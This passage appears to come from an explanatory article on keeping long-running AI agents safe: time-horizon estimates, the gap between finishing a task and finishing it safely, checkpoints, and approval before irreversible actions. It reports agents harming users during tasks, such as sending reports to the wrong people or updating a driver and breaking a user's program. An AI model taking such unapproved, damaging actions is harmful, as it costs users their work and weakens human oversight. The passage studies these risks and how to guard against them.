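The 99% figures are the least certain. Ord notes that the type of curve METR uses fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but gives a task length for 99% success about 20 times as long. METR's 80% figures are also estimates from its fitted curve.

None of these numbers measures how often an agent does harm. An agent can finish a report correctly but send it to the wrong people, or fail to finish it without harming anyone. In Zhao and colleagues' household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra reached the goal in 97.5% of runs without predictions, but the benchmark could confirm that it had done so safely in only 27.5%. A developer therefore can't infer a safety horizon from a time horizon, because an agent that completes 23-minute tasks 99% of the time may still need a check before a command that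 takes one second.

### Checkpoints, undo and approval

If predictions are useful for only a few steps, an agent on a day-long task needs other ways to keep errors from building up, such as checkpoints. At a checkpoint, a program or a person tests the actual state of the work and saves a copy. The test plays the same role as a robot's sensor readings, and the saved copy can serve as a fallback if a trial run has confirmed that it can be restored.

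Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new system in 40 actions, and only action 31, which deletes the old records, is irreversible. If a manager approves the whole plan at the start, the manager has to predict how the first 30 actions will turn out. If the agent has to ask just before action 31, nobody needs to make that prediction, because a program can compare the new records with the old ones first. The manager also reads one request instead of the 40 needed to approve each action separately. But the manager must still be able to refuse safely. If the agent has already told customers that the old system closes at midnight, the manager may have to approve the deletion or break a promise.

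Early checkpoints may be especially useful. If the failure rate falls during a 27-hour task, with k at 0.6, about a third of all failures would occur in the first tenth of the work, compared with 13% under a constant rate. This is only suggestive, because METR's data compare tasks of different lengths and don't record when an agent went wrong within a task.

When every action is reversible, an agent can try alternatives instead of predicting their outcomes. Gu and colleagues compared the two approaches on copies of websites that researchers could reset. An agent that tried actions and went back when they failed finished 26.2% of tasks, compared with 23.6% for WebDreamer, which predicts outcomes, and 17.6% for an agent with no look-ahead. Trying actions took about four times as long as predicting their outcomes. It is also impractical on live websites, where a reset can't undo actions such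 as placing an order or changing somebody's privacy settings. Prediction and approval are most valuable for such actions.

A developer also has to predict which actions will be irreversible. The Python upgrade looked like a routine change that the agent could undo. In a similar example from Xiong and colleagues, an agent updates a graphics driver to train a model and breaks a program the user had set up earlier. A list of dangerous commands might include neither action. The developer could instead require approval for every action not known to be reversible, but the agent would then interrupt people more often, and they might start approving requests without reading them.
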